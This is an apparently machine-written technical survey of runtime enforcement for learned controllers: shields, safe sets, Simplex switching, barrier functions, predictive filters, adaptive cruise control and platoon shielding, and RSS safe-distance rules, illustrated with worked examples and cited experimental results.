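# Runtime enforcement of safety properties on learned controllers in autonomous vehicles, water management and industrial hydraulics

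## Learned controllers, safety properties and shields

Runtime enforcement is a way to keep a machine out of dangerous states while it runs. A separate component between the controller and the machine checks each command and replaces any that could lead to harm. This component can work with any controller, but interest in it has grown with learned controllers, whose decisions come from training on data or simulation rather than from hand-written rules. A trained neural network may drive a car or run a valve very well on average, but its designers cannot tell from its weights what it will do in a situation its training did not cover.

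Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. The plant may be a car, a stormwater pond with a motorised outlet valve, a set of pumps in a mine, or the oil circuit that moves a press. These systems have little in common mechanically, but the reasoning about their safety is largely the same, and a simple example of a tank with five water levels can illustrate most of it.

### The control loop

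A digital controller reads the sensors, picks an action, holds that action for a fixed time and then reads the sensors again. The fixed time is the control period. It may be a few hundredths of a second in a car and many minutes at a pond. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write one turn of the loop as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here x(k) is the state of the plant at step k (for example, the water level, or a car's speed and its distance from the car in front), u(k) is the action, and w(k) is the disturbance, meaning anything that affects the plant but that the controller does not choose, such as rain or another driver's braking. Schoellig and colleagues also include model errors in w, since the function f that an engineer writes down never matches the real plant exactly.

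An engineer can model the disturbance w as random with known probabilities, or assume only that it stays within a fixed range. Absolute guarantees require the fixed range. The limit of that range is the disturbance bound, such as the heaviest rain or the hardest braking the design allows for.

Many plants are also hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with discrete switches. A water level rises smoothly, while the pump that lowers it is either on or off.

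### Why a penalty does not guarantee safety

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a reward or minimise a penalty. Penalising accidents during training helps make the controller safer, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a shortcut gains a delivery vehicle one point per trip but leads to a crash once in 10,000 trips. If each crash loses 1,000 points, the shortcut loses an average of 0.1 points per trip to crashes, so the controller with the highest reward always takes it. Raising the penalty to 100,000 points increases that average loss to 10 points per trip, so the best controller avoids the shortcut. But the controller can only learn this if it crashes during training, and a training run with 5,000 trips through the shortcut will more likely than not contain no crash. Learning from crashes is also tolerable only in a simulator.

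In their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write that a controller can still make unsafe choices after training, when it only applies what it has learned. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) provide some experimental support in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They trained a simulated car to drive around a block, penalising and restarting it each time it hit a wall. The car was still hitting walls when the simulation ended, while the same learner with an enforcer never hit one and learned faster. In a second task, a robot moved on a small grid with walls and bombs, and a large penalty kept the learner without an enforcer from ever reaching the best score. These toy problems show that a penalty can fail, but provide very little evidence of how often it would fail on a real plant.

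A more careful version of the penalty limits the expected total of some measure c of unsafe behaviour, so that E[Σ c(x, u)] ≤ d. Schoellig and colleagues note that this replaces strict guarantees with ones that hold only on average. A pond controller could meet the limit over a hundred years of simulated weather and still flood the street in one of those years.

### Safety properties, monitors and enforcers

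A safety property states that something bad never happens. Under the formal definition, which Alshiekh and colleagues use, every run of the system that violates the property contains a finite stretch that is enough to establish the violation, regardless of what follows. "The level in the tank never falls below one litre" is a safety property. So is "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds", although checking it takes some memory of the past.

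A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as a drone reaching its destination. No finite record of the flight can show a violation, because the drone may still arrive later. Adding a 30-minute deadline turns the statement into a safety property, because a violation can be observed once the time is up. The distinction matters in practice because an enforcer works by blocking actions, and blocking alone does not achieve a goal. For example, a car that stays parked satisfies every rule against running into other cars, but it doesn't get anywhere. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which the enforcer blocks any action that would make the goal unreachable, such as one that would drain the drone's battery before it arrives. This guarantees that the goal is reached only under further assumptions about the learner, for instance that it keeps trying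 new actions and eventually finds a way to the goal.

A monitor observes the running system and reports a violation or the risk of one, while an enforcer changes the controller's action. The two can share most of their code, but correctly reporting an overflow does not prevent it. An enforcer must intervene while a change of action can still help. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

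Some enforcement methods that work for software are also unsuitable for physical plants. A car on a motorway, for example, cannot be paused while a program checks its next action. Older enforcement methods for computer programs halted the program, suppressed or inserted single actions, or buffered actions until the sequence had proved harmless. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, rejected all of these for systems that must produce an output at every step.

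### The safe set

A shield must intervene before the system can leave the safe set S. This is the largest set of non-violating states in which every state has some action that leads back into S for every permitted disturbance. The same action must work for all permitted disturbances because the controller has to act before the disturbance, such as the amount of rain, is known.

For a plant with finitely many states, a computer can find S by deletion. It starts with every non-violating state and deletes each one that has no action guaranteed to lead back into the remaining set. A deletion may leave other states without such an action, so the computer repeats the process until a full pass deletes nothing. The remaining set has the required property. It is also the largest such set, because it contains every other set with that property. Each state in such a set has an action guaranteed to lead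 back into that set, so none of its states can be the first to be deleted. Könighofer and colleagues do the same calculation in reverse, starting with the unsafe states and repeatedly adding "dangerous" ones, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the controller does. The work grows linearly with the size of the model.

A shield is an enforcer derived from such a calculation. It allows an action in a given state only if the plant would then remain inside S under every permitted disturbance. A shield that blocks only the actions that fail this test is maximally permissive.

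The tank's level must stay between 1 and 5 at the end of every step. In each step, rain adds 0, 1 or 2 units, and the valve drains 2 units if open and none if closed.

| Level now | Next level, valve closed | Next level, valve open | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | closed |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | closed |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 | either |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 2 to 4 | open |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 | open |

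Every level has at least one action that keeps the tank within its limits, so the first pass deletes nothing and S is the whole range from 1 to 5. The shield forces "closed" at levels 1 and 2 and "open" at levels 4 and 5. At level 3 it allows either action, so the learned controller can hold water back, for example to let dirt settle. A shield that also forced "open" at level 3 would keep the tank just as safe, but it would not be maximally permissive.

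If rain can add up to 3 units per step, the tank can rise from level 5 to 6 with the valve open and higher with it closed, so the first pass deletes level 5. The second pass deletes levels 2 and 4, because the only action that had been safe at each (closing the valve at 2, opening it at 4) can lead to 5. The third pass deletes the remaining levels, 1 and 3, because the only action that had been safe at each can lead to 2 or 4. The safe set is then empty, so no shield exists.

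This happens because an open valve drains 2 units while a storm can bring 3, so the level can rise by one unit every step whatever the controller does. A bigger valve alone would not solve the problem. If the open valve drained 3 units, level 3 would have no safe action (closing the valve could take the level to 6, and opening it could take the level to 0). Every other level can lead to level 3, so the deletion would again remove everything. With both the bigger valve and a sixth level in the tank, every level has a safe action. Whether a shield exists therefore depends on the strength of the actuator and on how much room the plant has to absorb a mistake, and changing the disturbance bound by one unit can be enough to eliminate the shield entirely.

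Timing rules quickly enlarge the model. Alshiekh and colleagues modelled a 100-litre hot-water tank whose inlet valve had to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The inflow was 1 to 2 litres per second with the valve open, and the outflow was 0 to 1. Combining the tank's behaviour with the timing rule gave 602 states. The shield, generated automatically from this model, forbade opening the valve above level 93, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would add 6 litres and take the tank past its limit of 99. When the water was low, the shield opened the valve until the level reached 4.

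### What the guarantee covers

If three units of rain fell in one step, the shield designed for at most two would keep running. At level 5 it would open the valve as designed, but the tank would still overflow. The theorem would still hold, because it covers only steps with at most two units of rain.

Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not protect against reaching it. A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system recognised the pedestrian. Alshiekh and colleagues build the assumption that the model is correct into their construction. They compute the safe set by solving a game between controller and environment, and they count any run in which the plant behaves in a way the model excludes as a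 win for the controller. This is mathematically reasonable, since no method can guarantee anything about a plant it describes wrongly, but somebody has to check the description separately.

The other limit is the size of the model. The deletion procedure needs a list of states, but quantities such as water level are continuous, so engineers divide them into cells. With 100 cells per quantity, a plant with two quantities has 10,000 cells and one with six has a trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, and they recommend leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety. For example, a shield against collisions can ignore a drone's destination, even though the drone's controller needs it. If a designer cannot rule out every accident even with the reduced model, they can accept a small probability of violation and compute a probabilistic shield instead.

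### Before or after the controller

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes both versions as functions. A pre-shield takes the state and returns the set of actions the controller may choose from. A post-shield takes the state and the controller's chosen action, and returns either that action or a safe replacement. When the tank is at level 2, the pre-shield allows only "closed", while the post-shield sends "closed" to the valve if the controller chooses "open".

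The replacement is called the fallback. It can be a fixed action such as braking, the safe action that the learned controller rated highest, or a complete second controller. A fallback is also needed when the plant has left the safe set because of an oversized disturbance or a faulty sensor. No action is then guaranteed to be safe, and the usual response is a standard emergency action or the least risky action available.

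A post-shield is easy to attach because it works on a finished controller, which needs no information about the shield. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions; several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield causes more trouble during training, because when it replaces the action the controller proposed, the reward that follows belongs to the replacement. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action that was carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues considered either punishing the rejected proposal or giving it the reward of its replacement. They found that under either rule the shield has to stay on after training, since the final controller may still propose unsafe actions. It seems right to keep a pre-shield on as well, because a controller that has never been able to try the forbidden actions has no data on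 what they do.

A shield can help or hinder learning. In one demonstration in the 2025 review, a drone had to deliver packages while another drone moved about the same grid. With a pre-shield, the delivery drone never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded learner took. According to the review, however, a restrictive shield can keep a learner from the experience it needs to generalise. How much the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield reduces performance has to be measured on the particular plant.

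### Simplex, barrier functions and predictive filters

Control engineers developed similar devices by other methods and usually call them safety filters. The filters differ mainly in how they represent the safe set.

The Simplex architecture switches between two whole controllers. An advanced controller, which nobody has been able to verify, runs the plant most of the time, and a simple trusted one takes over when necessary. In words:

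action = the advanced controller's, if the plant will still be recoverable afterwards; otherwise the trusted controller's

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the trusted controller keeps the plant in recoverable states forever. These states always lie within the safe set and usually cover only part of it, because one fixed controller has to handle every recovery. A common rule is to switch to the trusted controller when the state is close enough to the edge of the recoverable region that it could leave within one control period. If a pond can rise by at most 2 centimetres a minute and the check runs every five minutes, the switch happens once the water is within 10 centimetres of the highest recoverable level. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives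 the example of the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, using the control laws of the older 747, can handle. The trusted part can be simpler still. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre to save aircraft from flying into the ground.

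Classical Simplex needs advance proof that the trusted backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. Model predictive shielding works similarly. At each update it simulates one control period under the learned controller followed by the backup manoeuvre, and it accepts the learned action if the whole simulated path stays safe and ends in a region known to be safe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that such methods often intervene more than they need to, because they test whether the backup would succeed rather than whether the learned controller would stay safe if left alone.

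A control barrier function does without a second controller. It is a function b of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe region and negative outside it, so that b works as a safety margin. The filter picks the action closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies

b(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · b(present state), with γ between 0 and 1

which is a simple case of the condition in Schoellig and colleagues. With γ = 0.2, a pond that is 50 centimetres below its brim must still be at least 40 below it one step later, and then 32. The plant may approach the limit, but ever more slowly. Evaluating the condition is cheap. The hard part is finding a b for which a suitable action always exists. The distance to the car ahead will not do by itself, because at high speed the gap may still be positive when no amount of braking can save it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe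 Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds two practical complaints: the computing cost of an optimisation in every control period, and chattering, a rapid flicker between commands that would be hard on any valve.

A predictive safety filter plans ahead. In every control period it looks for a sequence of actions such that

the first action is as close as possible to the proposal, every predicted state obeys the limits, and the last one lies in a small region already known to be safe

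It carries out the first action, discards the rest and plans again. The learned controller's proposal passes through unchanged if it can begin such a plan. Nobody has to compute a large safe set beforehand, so the method suits plants with too many quantities for a grid. However, the computer must solve an optimisation problem within the control period, which can be difficult for a nonlinear plant. Neither formula here includes a disturbance, but Schoellig and colleagues describe robust versions that add margin to cover it.

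### How shielding developed

The idea is older than the learned controllers to which it is now applied. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, described a plant as a generator of event sequences and reduced the search for a supervisor to finding the largest controllable subset of the legal sequences, which is recognisably the same problem as finding the largest safe set. Simplex came out of industrial practice in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that refused a proven process improvement because the last change to its control code had stopped production. Their architecture let engineers try new software on a running plant with the old software ready to take over. Bloem and colleagues introduced the term "shield" in 2015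 in work on digital hardware. Their running example was a traffic light that must never show green to both roads, however complicated the program controlling it. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a paper that circulated in 2017 and was published in 2018, and Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method using a theorem prover. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the early applications were computer games, and robots and autonomous driving followed only recently. Pranger and Könighofer wrote in 2026 that shielding had still seen little use in reinforcement learning, which they attributed to awkward tools and the skill needed to write a formal model. Their own software connects shields to the standard training programs, but users still need a hand-written model of the plant.

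## Adaptive cruise control: a shield computed from simulation

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. The hand-written model that a shield needs is short here. Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist published one in 2015, and researchers have since used versions of it to test new ways of computing shields. The controller drives the rear car, called Ego, and the environment drives the car ahead, called Front. Once a second each car picks an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s², and Ego has to choose before it knows what Front will do. *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*, by Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, gives speeds from 10 m/s in reverse to 20 m/s forwards and a range of 200 metres for Ego's sensor. Ego should follow Front as closely as it can without ever letting the gap fall below 5 metres.

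The gap Ego needs depends on both cars' speeds. Suppose Ego is driving at 20 m/s and Front at 10 m/s when Front starts to brake, and Front keeps braking until it is reversing at full speed. Even if Ego starts braking at the same moment, the gap shrinks by 100 metres before Front reaches its top reverse speed and by another 25 before Ego does. Ego therefore needs a gap of 130 metres at the start, whereas 5 metres is enough if the speeds are equal. The model assumes that Front never brakes harder than 2 m/s². That is gentle by road standards, so a shield computed from this model does not guarantee safety if a real driver ahead makes an emergency stop.

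The 2015 safety strategy was computed from a hand-designed model, although the strategy itself is sometimes described as hand-designed. According to the website of UPPAAL, the family of verification tools behind this work, the researchers wrote a simplified version of the problem with whole-number speeds and distances. A game solver called Uppaal Tiga then computed which actions keep the gap above 5 metres whatever Front does. When Ego chose its accelerations at random, it came too close within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs. The computed strategy, which would now be called a pre-shield, prevented this but allowed Ego to fall a long way behind. A reinforcement learner then picked among the permitted actions to keep the distance small, which reduced the average gap from 138 to 24.

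The whole-number model gives the exact gap once a second, but it ignores what happens in between. If Ego is 2 m/s faster than Front, and Ego brakes while Front accelerates, the gap after one second is the same as before. Halfway through that second it was half a metre smaller. Larsen, le Coent and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Control Synthesis for Continuous Systems in Uppaal Tiga*, classed the 2015 strategy as "non guaranteed" and added bounds on the continuous motion. Their guaranteed strategy was only slightly more conservative, which is what one would expect when the error is this small. Goorden and colleagues tightened the bounds by solving the equations of motion exactly. With d for the gap, v for speed and a for acceleration, the gap after t seconds is

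d + (v_Front − v_Ego) · t + ½ (a_Front − a_Ego) · t²

and the lowest point of this curve within the second is easy to calculate. Computing the strategy still took a server with 100 GB of memory. The approach also relies on equations that somebody can solve, and many plants don't have them.

### Cells and sample points

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, replaced the equations with simulation. Their method needs a program that can start the plant in any state and run it for one control period. It has four steps:

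1. Divide the state space into cells. The cruise model has three quantities (two speeds and the gap), so each cell is a small box. One cell might hold every state with Ego between 10 and 10.5 m/s, Front between 8 and 8.5 m/s, and a gap between 40 and 40.5 metres.
2. Place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which makes n³ points for the cruise model. From every point, simulate one control period under each action that Ego could take.
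3. Record the cell in which each simulation ends. If at least one run from cell A under "accelerate" ends in cell B, then B counts as reachable from A under that action.
4. Solve the resulting game by deletion, as for the water tank, starting with the cells that lie wholly within the safety limits and using the recorded successors.

The sampling also has to cover the environment's random behavior. Brorholt and colleagues either treat the random quantity as another dimension of the grid or, where they know its worst value, use that. During driving, the shield only looks up the cell containing the current state and reads off the permitted actions.

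The cruise-control results depended heavily on cell size. The percentages in the table are 99% confidence intervals for the probability that a run stays safe.

| Cell size | Cells | Points per dimension (n) | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | starting state counted as unsafe |
| 0.5 | 1.5 million | 2 | 13 min 16 s | 99.9995% to 100% safe |
| 0.5 | 1.5 million | 3 | 23 min 3 s | 99.9995% to 100% safe |
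| 0.5 | 1.5 million | 4 | 35 min 55 s | 99.9995% to 100% safe |

Halving the cell size multiplies the number of cells by eight, because the grid has three dimensions. With four points per dimension, the finer grid requires nearly 290 million one-second simulations, before counting Front's choices. The simulations ran on an ordinary desktop processor.

The coarse grid probably fails because it makes the calculation too cautious. If both cars are in the cell for 10 to 11 m/s, Ego may be almost 1 m/s faster or slower than Front, and the grid cannot distinguish these cases. The calculation has to allow for the worst case at every step, so it adds up losses of distance that would not occur between real cars, until even the starting state appears unsafe. Smaller cells reduce this effect.

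### Missed transitions

Sampling introduces an error in the opposite direction. The states in one cell spread out during the control period and may end up in, say, five different cells. If the sample points land in only four of them, the fifth transition is not recorded. If the fifth cell is unsafe, the shield will permit an action that can lead into it. Brorholt and colleagues have a theorem that a safe strategy for the cells is also safe for the plant, but it requires the complete set of transitions. Sampling can miss some, so the theorem no longer applies and the shield's safety has to be measured.

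They measured the gaps in the record directly on another model, a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. The player can hit the ball every tenth of a second, but a hit only works when the ball is at least 4 metres up. They simulated one step from each of 100 million random states and checked whether the record contained the transition. With three points per dimension and cells no larger than 1, the record contained it in more than 99% of cases. Most missed transitions do no harm, because a missed cell usually lies next to recorded ones. If the missed cell is unsafe, its neighbours often are too, so the shield forbids the action anyway.

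Too few sample points can still produce a bad shield. With two points per dimension on the coarser of two ball grids, testing found an unsafe run. In the same paper's voltage converter example, two points per dimension on the coarsest grid produced a shield that passed every test, but three or four points revealed transitions that made the starting state unsafe. The first shield existed only because the sampling had missed those transitions. This doesn't prove the shield was dangerous, since the grid itself exaggerates risk, but a designer should increase the number of points and check that the result stays the same.

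Brorholt and colleagues tested a finished shield by attaching it to a controller that acted at random, because a trained controller might behave well by itself and hardly need the shield. They saw no violations in a million episodes, which is still compatible with a true rate of about five violations per million. If each episode lasted 120 seconds, as in their training experiment, the test covered about 33,000 hours of driving, and the true rate could be as high as one violation every 6,700 hours. This upper limit reflects the size of the test and may be a poor measure of the shield's safety. More episodes without a violation would lower it.

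The test also draws Front's behaviour at random, which is a harder problem. If Front chose each of its three accelerations equally often, it would brake for ten seconds in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts. The test therefore rarely includes the worst cases, while a proof covers all of them.

Sampling is attractive because it takes less computation. Brorholt and colleagues compared it with JuliaReach, a program that computes a region certain to contain every state the plant can reach. For the bouncing ball, with 3.6 million cells, their method took 19 minutes with four sample points per dimension, and JuliaReach took 41 hours. JuliaReach also had to divide each tenth of a second into 100 time steps. With 50 steps, it ran for more than 24 hours and then classified the starting state as unsafe. The two successful shields were largely the same, though JuliaReach's was slightly more conservative.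 The ball should have been a favourable case for JuliaReach, since its motion between bounces follows linear equations.

The paper makes no such comparison for the cars. The argument for sampling is weaker there because Goorden and colleagues had a proved strategy for essentially the same problem, although computing it required a large server. Sampling is more useful for plants that nobody can solve analytically. The same procedure, with a different simulator, also produced a shield for an industrial oil pump.

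### Training with and without the shield

Brorholt and colleagues then compared controllers trained without a shield, controllers given a post-shield after training, and controllers trained with a pre-shield from the start. For the first two groups, they penalised safety violations during training by 0, 10, 100 or 1,000. They trained each controller ten times and evaluated every result on 1,000 runs. The pattern was similar for the cars and the other four models. With a low penalty, the unshielded controllers had the lowest costs but broke the safety rule. Higher penalties reduced the violations, but even a penalty of 1,000 did not guarantee that none would occur.

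Brorholt and colleagues scored each cruise controller by adding up its gap to the car ahead over 120 seconds, so a lower score means closer following. For controllers trained with a penalty of 10, they tried several ways for a post-shield to choose an action when it rejects the controller's choice and two safe ones remain.

| Shield and choice of replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
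| Post-shield, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, chosen to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, chosen to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, safe action the controller rates highest | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | not applicable |

Dividing these costs by 120 seconds gives an average gap of about 95 metres with random replacements and 58 metres with the pre-shield. Both cars drove under the same safety rule, so the difference comes from what the controllers had learned. A penalty of 10 equals the cost of following one metre further back for ten seconds, which gave the unshielded learner little reason to avoid a collision. It could learn a strategy that depends on unsafe actions. When the post-shield blocks one of these actions, the car ends up in a situation that the rest of its strategy doesn't suit, and it falls further behind.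 The pre-shielded learner never had those actions available. It learned to approach the limit and stay there, and all its training was in the kind of driving it would do later.

The table also suggests that improving the post-shield would not help much. Training its replacement rule for another 4,000 episodes to minimise cost reduced it by only 5%, compared with 39% for the pre-shield. Braking is presumably often the only action left at the edge of the safe set, so the rule has nothing to optimise.

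This finding is compatible with an earlier experiment that appears to contradict it. In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), a learner controlling several cars that followed a leader did better when the shield came on only after training than when it was on throughout. Both arms of that experiment used a post-shield, which, unlike a pre-shield, muddles the learner's rewards if it is active during training. Together, the two findings favour either a pre-shield from the start or no shield until training is over. The 2020 experiment also shows how chance misleads a learner. The leading car chose accelerations uniformly at random, so it hardly ever braked continuously from full speed to a standstill, and the unshielded learner exploited the low risk by driving too close.

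### Fewer cells through better coordinates

The number of cells limits the whole method, and rectangular cells often suit a plant badly. The boundary between safe and unsafe states is usually curved, and a grid can follow a curve only with very small boxes. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, kept the boxes and changed the coordinates. For the bouncing ball, they replaced height by mechanical energy,

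E = m·g·p + ½·m·v²

where m is the ball's mass, g is gravity, p is height and v is velocity. In free flight, p and v change constantly while E stays the same. On a grid of energy and velocity, a ball in flight therefore moves along a straight row of cells, and the boundary of the safe set becomes nearly straight as well. The shield needed 650 cells where the old grid had 520,000, and the computing time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds.

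To find the successors of a cell in the new coordinates, the method converts its states to the original coordinates, simulates the plant there, and converts the results back. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way is also valid in the original coordinates. The proof assumes a complete set of transitions, so it does not make up for any that sampling misses. The coordinates also need to be chosen carefully. When energy and height replaced energy and velocity, the method marked every cell unsafe, because energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

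The gains on two other models were smaller. For a satellite that must avoid obstacles, polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300. For a pole balanced on a cart, no conserved quantity was available, so the researchers fitted a curve to a rough first estimate of the boundary and measured distance from that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400. They did not try cruise control. A natural candidate there would be the gap left if both cars braked as hard as possible until they reached full reverse, since this gap stays constant while both are braking.

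A shield also has to fit into the car's computer. The 2015 line of work produced a cruise-control strategy that listed almost 6 million configurations. In *SOS* (2019), Ashok, Křetínský and colleagues converted it into a decision tree, a series of simple questions such as "is the gap below 20?", with about 2,713 nodes. The tree remained safe because each leaf permitted only actions that were safe in every configuration it covered. Accepting a somewhat larger gap between the cars reduced the tree to 1,247 nodes.

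Most of these steps are now automatic. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the sampling method into UPPAAL, where users previously had to write the sampling code for each model by hand. The tool handles randomness less rigorously than the 2023 method, which covered random effects systematically as an extra dimension of the grid. Because the tool cannot always detect where a model is random, it draws random values and repeats the draw as often as the user specifies. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss corner cases. Users also have to decide what happens at the edge of the grid. If they declare it safe to leave the grid, the shield permits more actions, but the guarantee then depends on that declaration being right.

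### Platoons

A platoon is a line of cars in which each follows the one ahead. Each added car adds a speed and a gap, so a shield for the whole line soon becomes impossible to compute. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to compute one for three cars and stopped after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the computation done. They succeeded only by lowering the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, and the computation still took 78 minutes.

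The alternative is to give each car its own shield, based on its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In the obvious version of this, the calculation finds a shield only for the last car. Any other car can be hit from behind by a careless follower, whatever it does. In the model, a collision brings both cars to an uncontrollable halt, so the car that was hit can no longer get out of the way if the car ahead reverses.

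Brorholt and colleagues solved this with assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from program verification in which the proof for each component may rely on guarantees already proved for others. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without any assumptions, that it will not hit the car in front. The shield for the second-to-last car can then rely on the assumption that nothing will hit that car from behind, which is enough for the shield to exist. This shield provides the same guarantee for the next car, and so on up the line. The order matters because if two cars' guarantees each depended on the other, the reasoning would be circular.

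All the followers face the same problem, so they can use the same shield. Computing it took 3 seconds for the 50-metre limit and 6.5 seconds for the full 200 metres, and Brorholt and colleagues used it for a platoon of ten cars. The cars need no radio link because the shields already encode each car's responsibilities. The guarantee is absolute, but it covers a model with discretised speeds and distances, and it requires every follower to use the shield. If a human driver joined the line and hit the car ahead, that car's own guarantee would no longer hold, and the failure could spread forwards.

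The shields also made it possible to train the cars one at a time. Because the shields remove the danger from behind, each car's situation depends only on the cars ahead of it, so the first follower can learn its strategy alone, then the second, and so on. The aim in this experiment was to minimise the sum of all nine gaps over 100 seconds. Random driving gave a total of 71,871, and a single controller for all the cars barely reduced it. Training car by car reduced it to 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres.

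For comparison, they trained an unshielded platoon with MAPPO, a leading algorithm for teams of learners. Its best controller had a cost of only 16,854, or about 19 metres per gap. The cars achieved this by driving very close together, at the risk of a crash. The penalty for unsafe states was 1,600 per step, which the researchers reached by doubling it from 100 until safety stopped improving. A significant share of runs still ended in violations, and results varied widely from one training run to the next. The shielded platoon's gaps were about ten metres longer than those of the best MAPPO controller. The experiment cannot show how much of this difference is needed for safety and how much comes from training each car without regard for those behind.

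*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rules of conduct to the distance limits. Its platoon has three cars by default, with speeds between 0 and 2 and a gap that must stay between 0 and 20, so the model is much smaller than the ten-car line and its cars cannot reverse. Besides collisions, the state records breaches of two protocols, "conservative-follow" and "smooth-lead". The second name suggests that the car in front has a duty too. If that duty could be enforced, following cars would no longer have to allow for the worst a leader could physically do, and they could safely drive closer.

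## Checking a planned manoeuvre: safe-distance rules and reachable sets

The cruise-control shields relied on a precomputed grid of only three quantities. City traffic involves far too many for such a grid. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, counted about 10^82 distinct situations with ten other road users and five lanes, even when each quantity could take only 20 values.

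Checkers for self-driving cars run while the car is driving. Several times a second, a planner, which may be a neural network, proposes a trajectory (a path and the car's speed at each point along it). The checker decides whether the car may follow it, and needs to consider only the traffic present at the time. It can check the gaps between cars against a safe-distance formula, or it can calculate everywhere the other road users could be in the next few seconds and look for a way to stay clear of them.

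One argument for such checks is that test driving can prove little. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. At 30 miles an hour, a self-driving car would need about 30 million miles of testing to demonstrate the same level of risk, and 30 billion to demonstrate a risk a thousand times lower. Any change to the planning software would mean starting the testing again. The result would also depend on luck, since a car that averages one fatal accident per million hours has about a 37% chance of completing a million hours without one.

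### A following distance from worst-case braking

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company that now uses their rules commercially. They called the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front. It assumes that the front car may suddenly brake to a standstill, and that the rear car reacts late and may be speeding up until then.

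The calculation uses the rear car's speed v_r, the front car's speed v_f and four assumed bounds: the rear car's response time ρ, its maximum acceleration a during that time, its minimum braking b afterwards, and the front car's maximum braking B.

1. During the response time the rear car covers at most v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2, and its speed rises to v_r + a·ρ.
2. It then brakes to a standstill over a further (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b).
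3. The front car, braking as hard as the rule allows for, stops after v_f²/(2B).

The rear car's total distance may exceed the front car's by no more than the gap it started with, so the minimum gap is

v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough as long as b is smaller than B. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the very start or at the end.

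With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Changing one bound at a time gives very different distances.

| Response time ρ | Own braking b | Front car's braking B | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 63 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 68 m |

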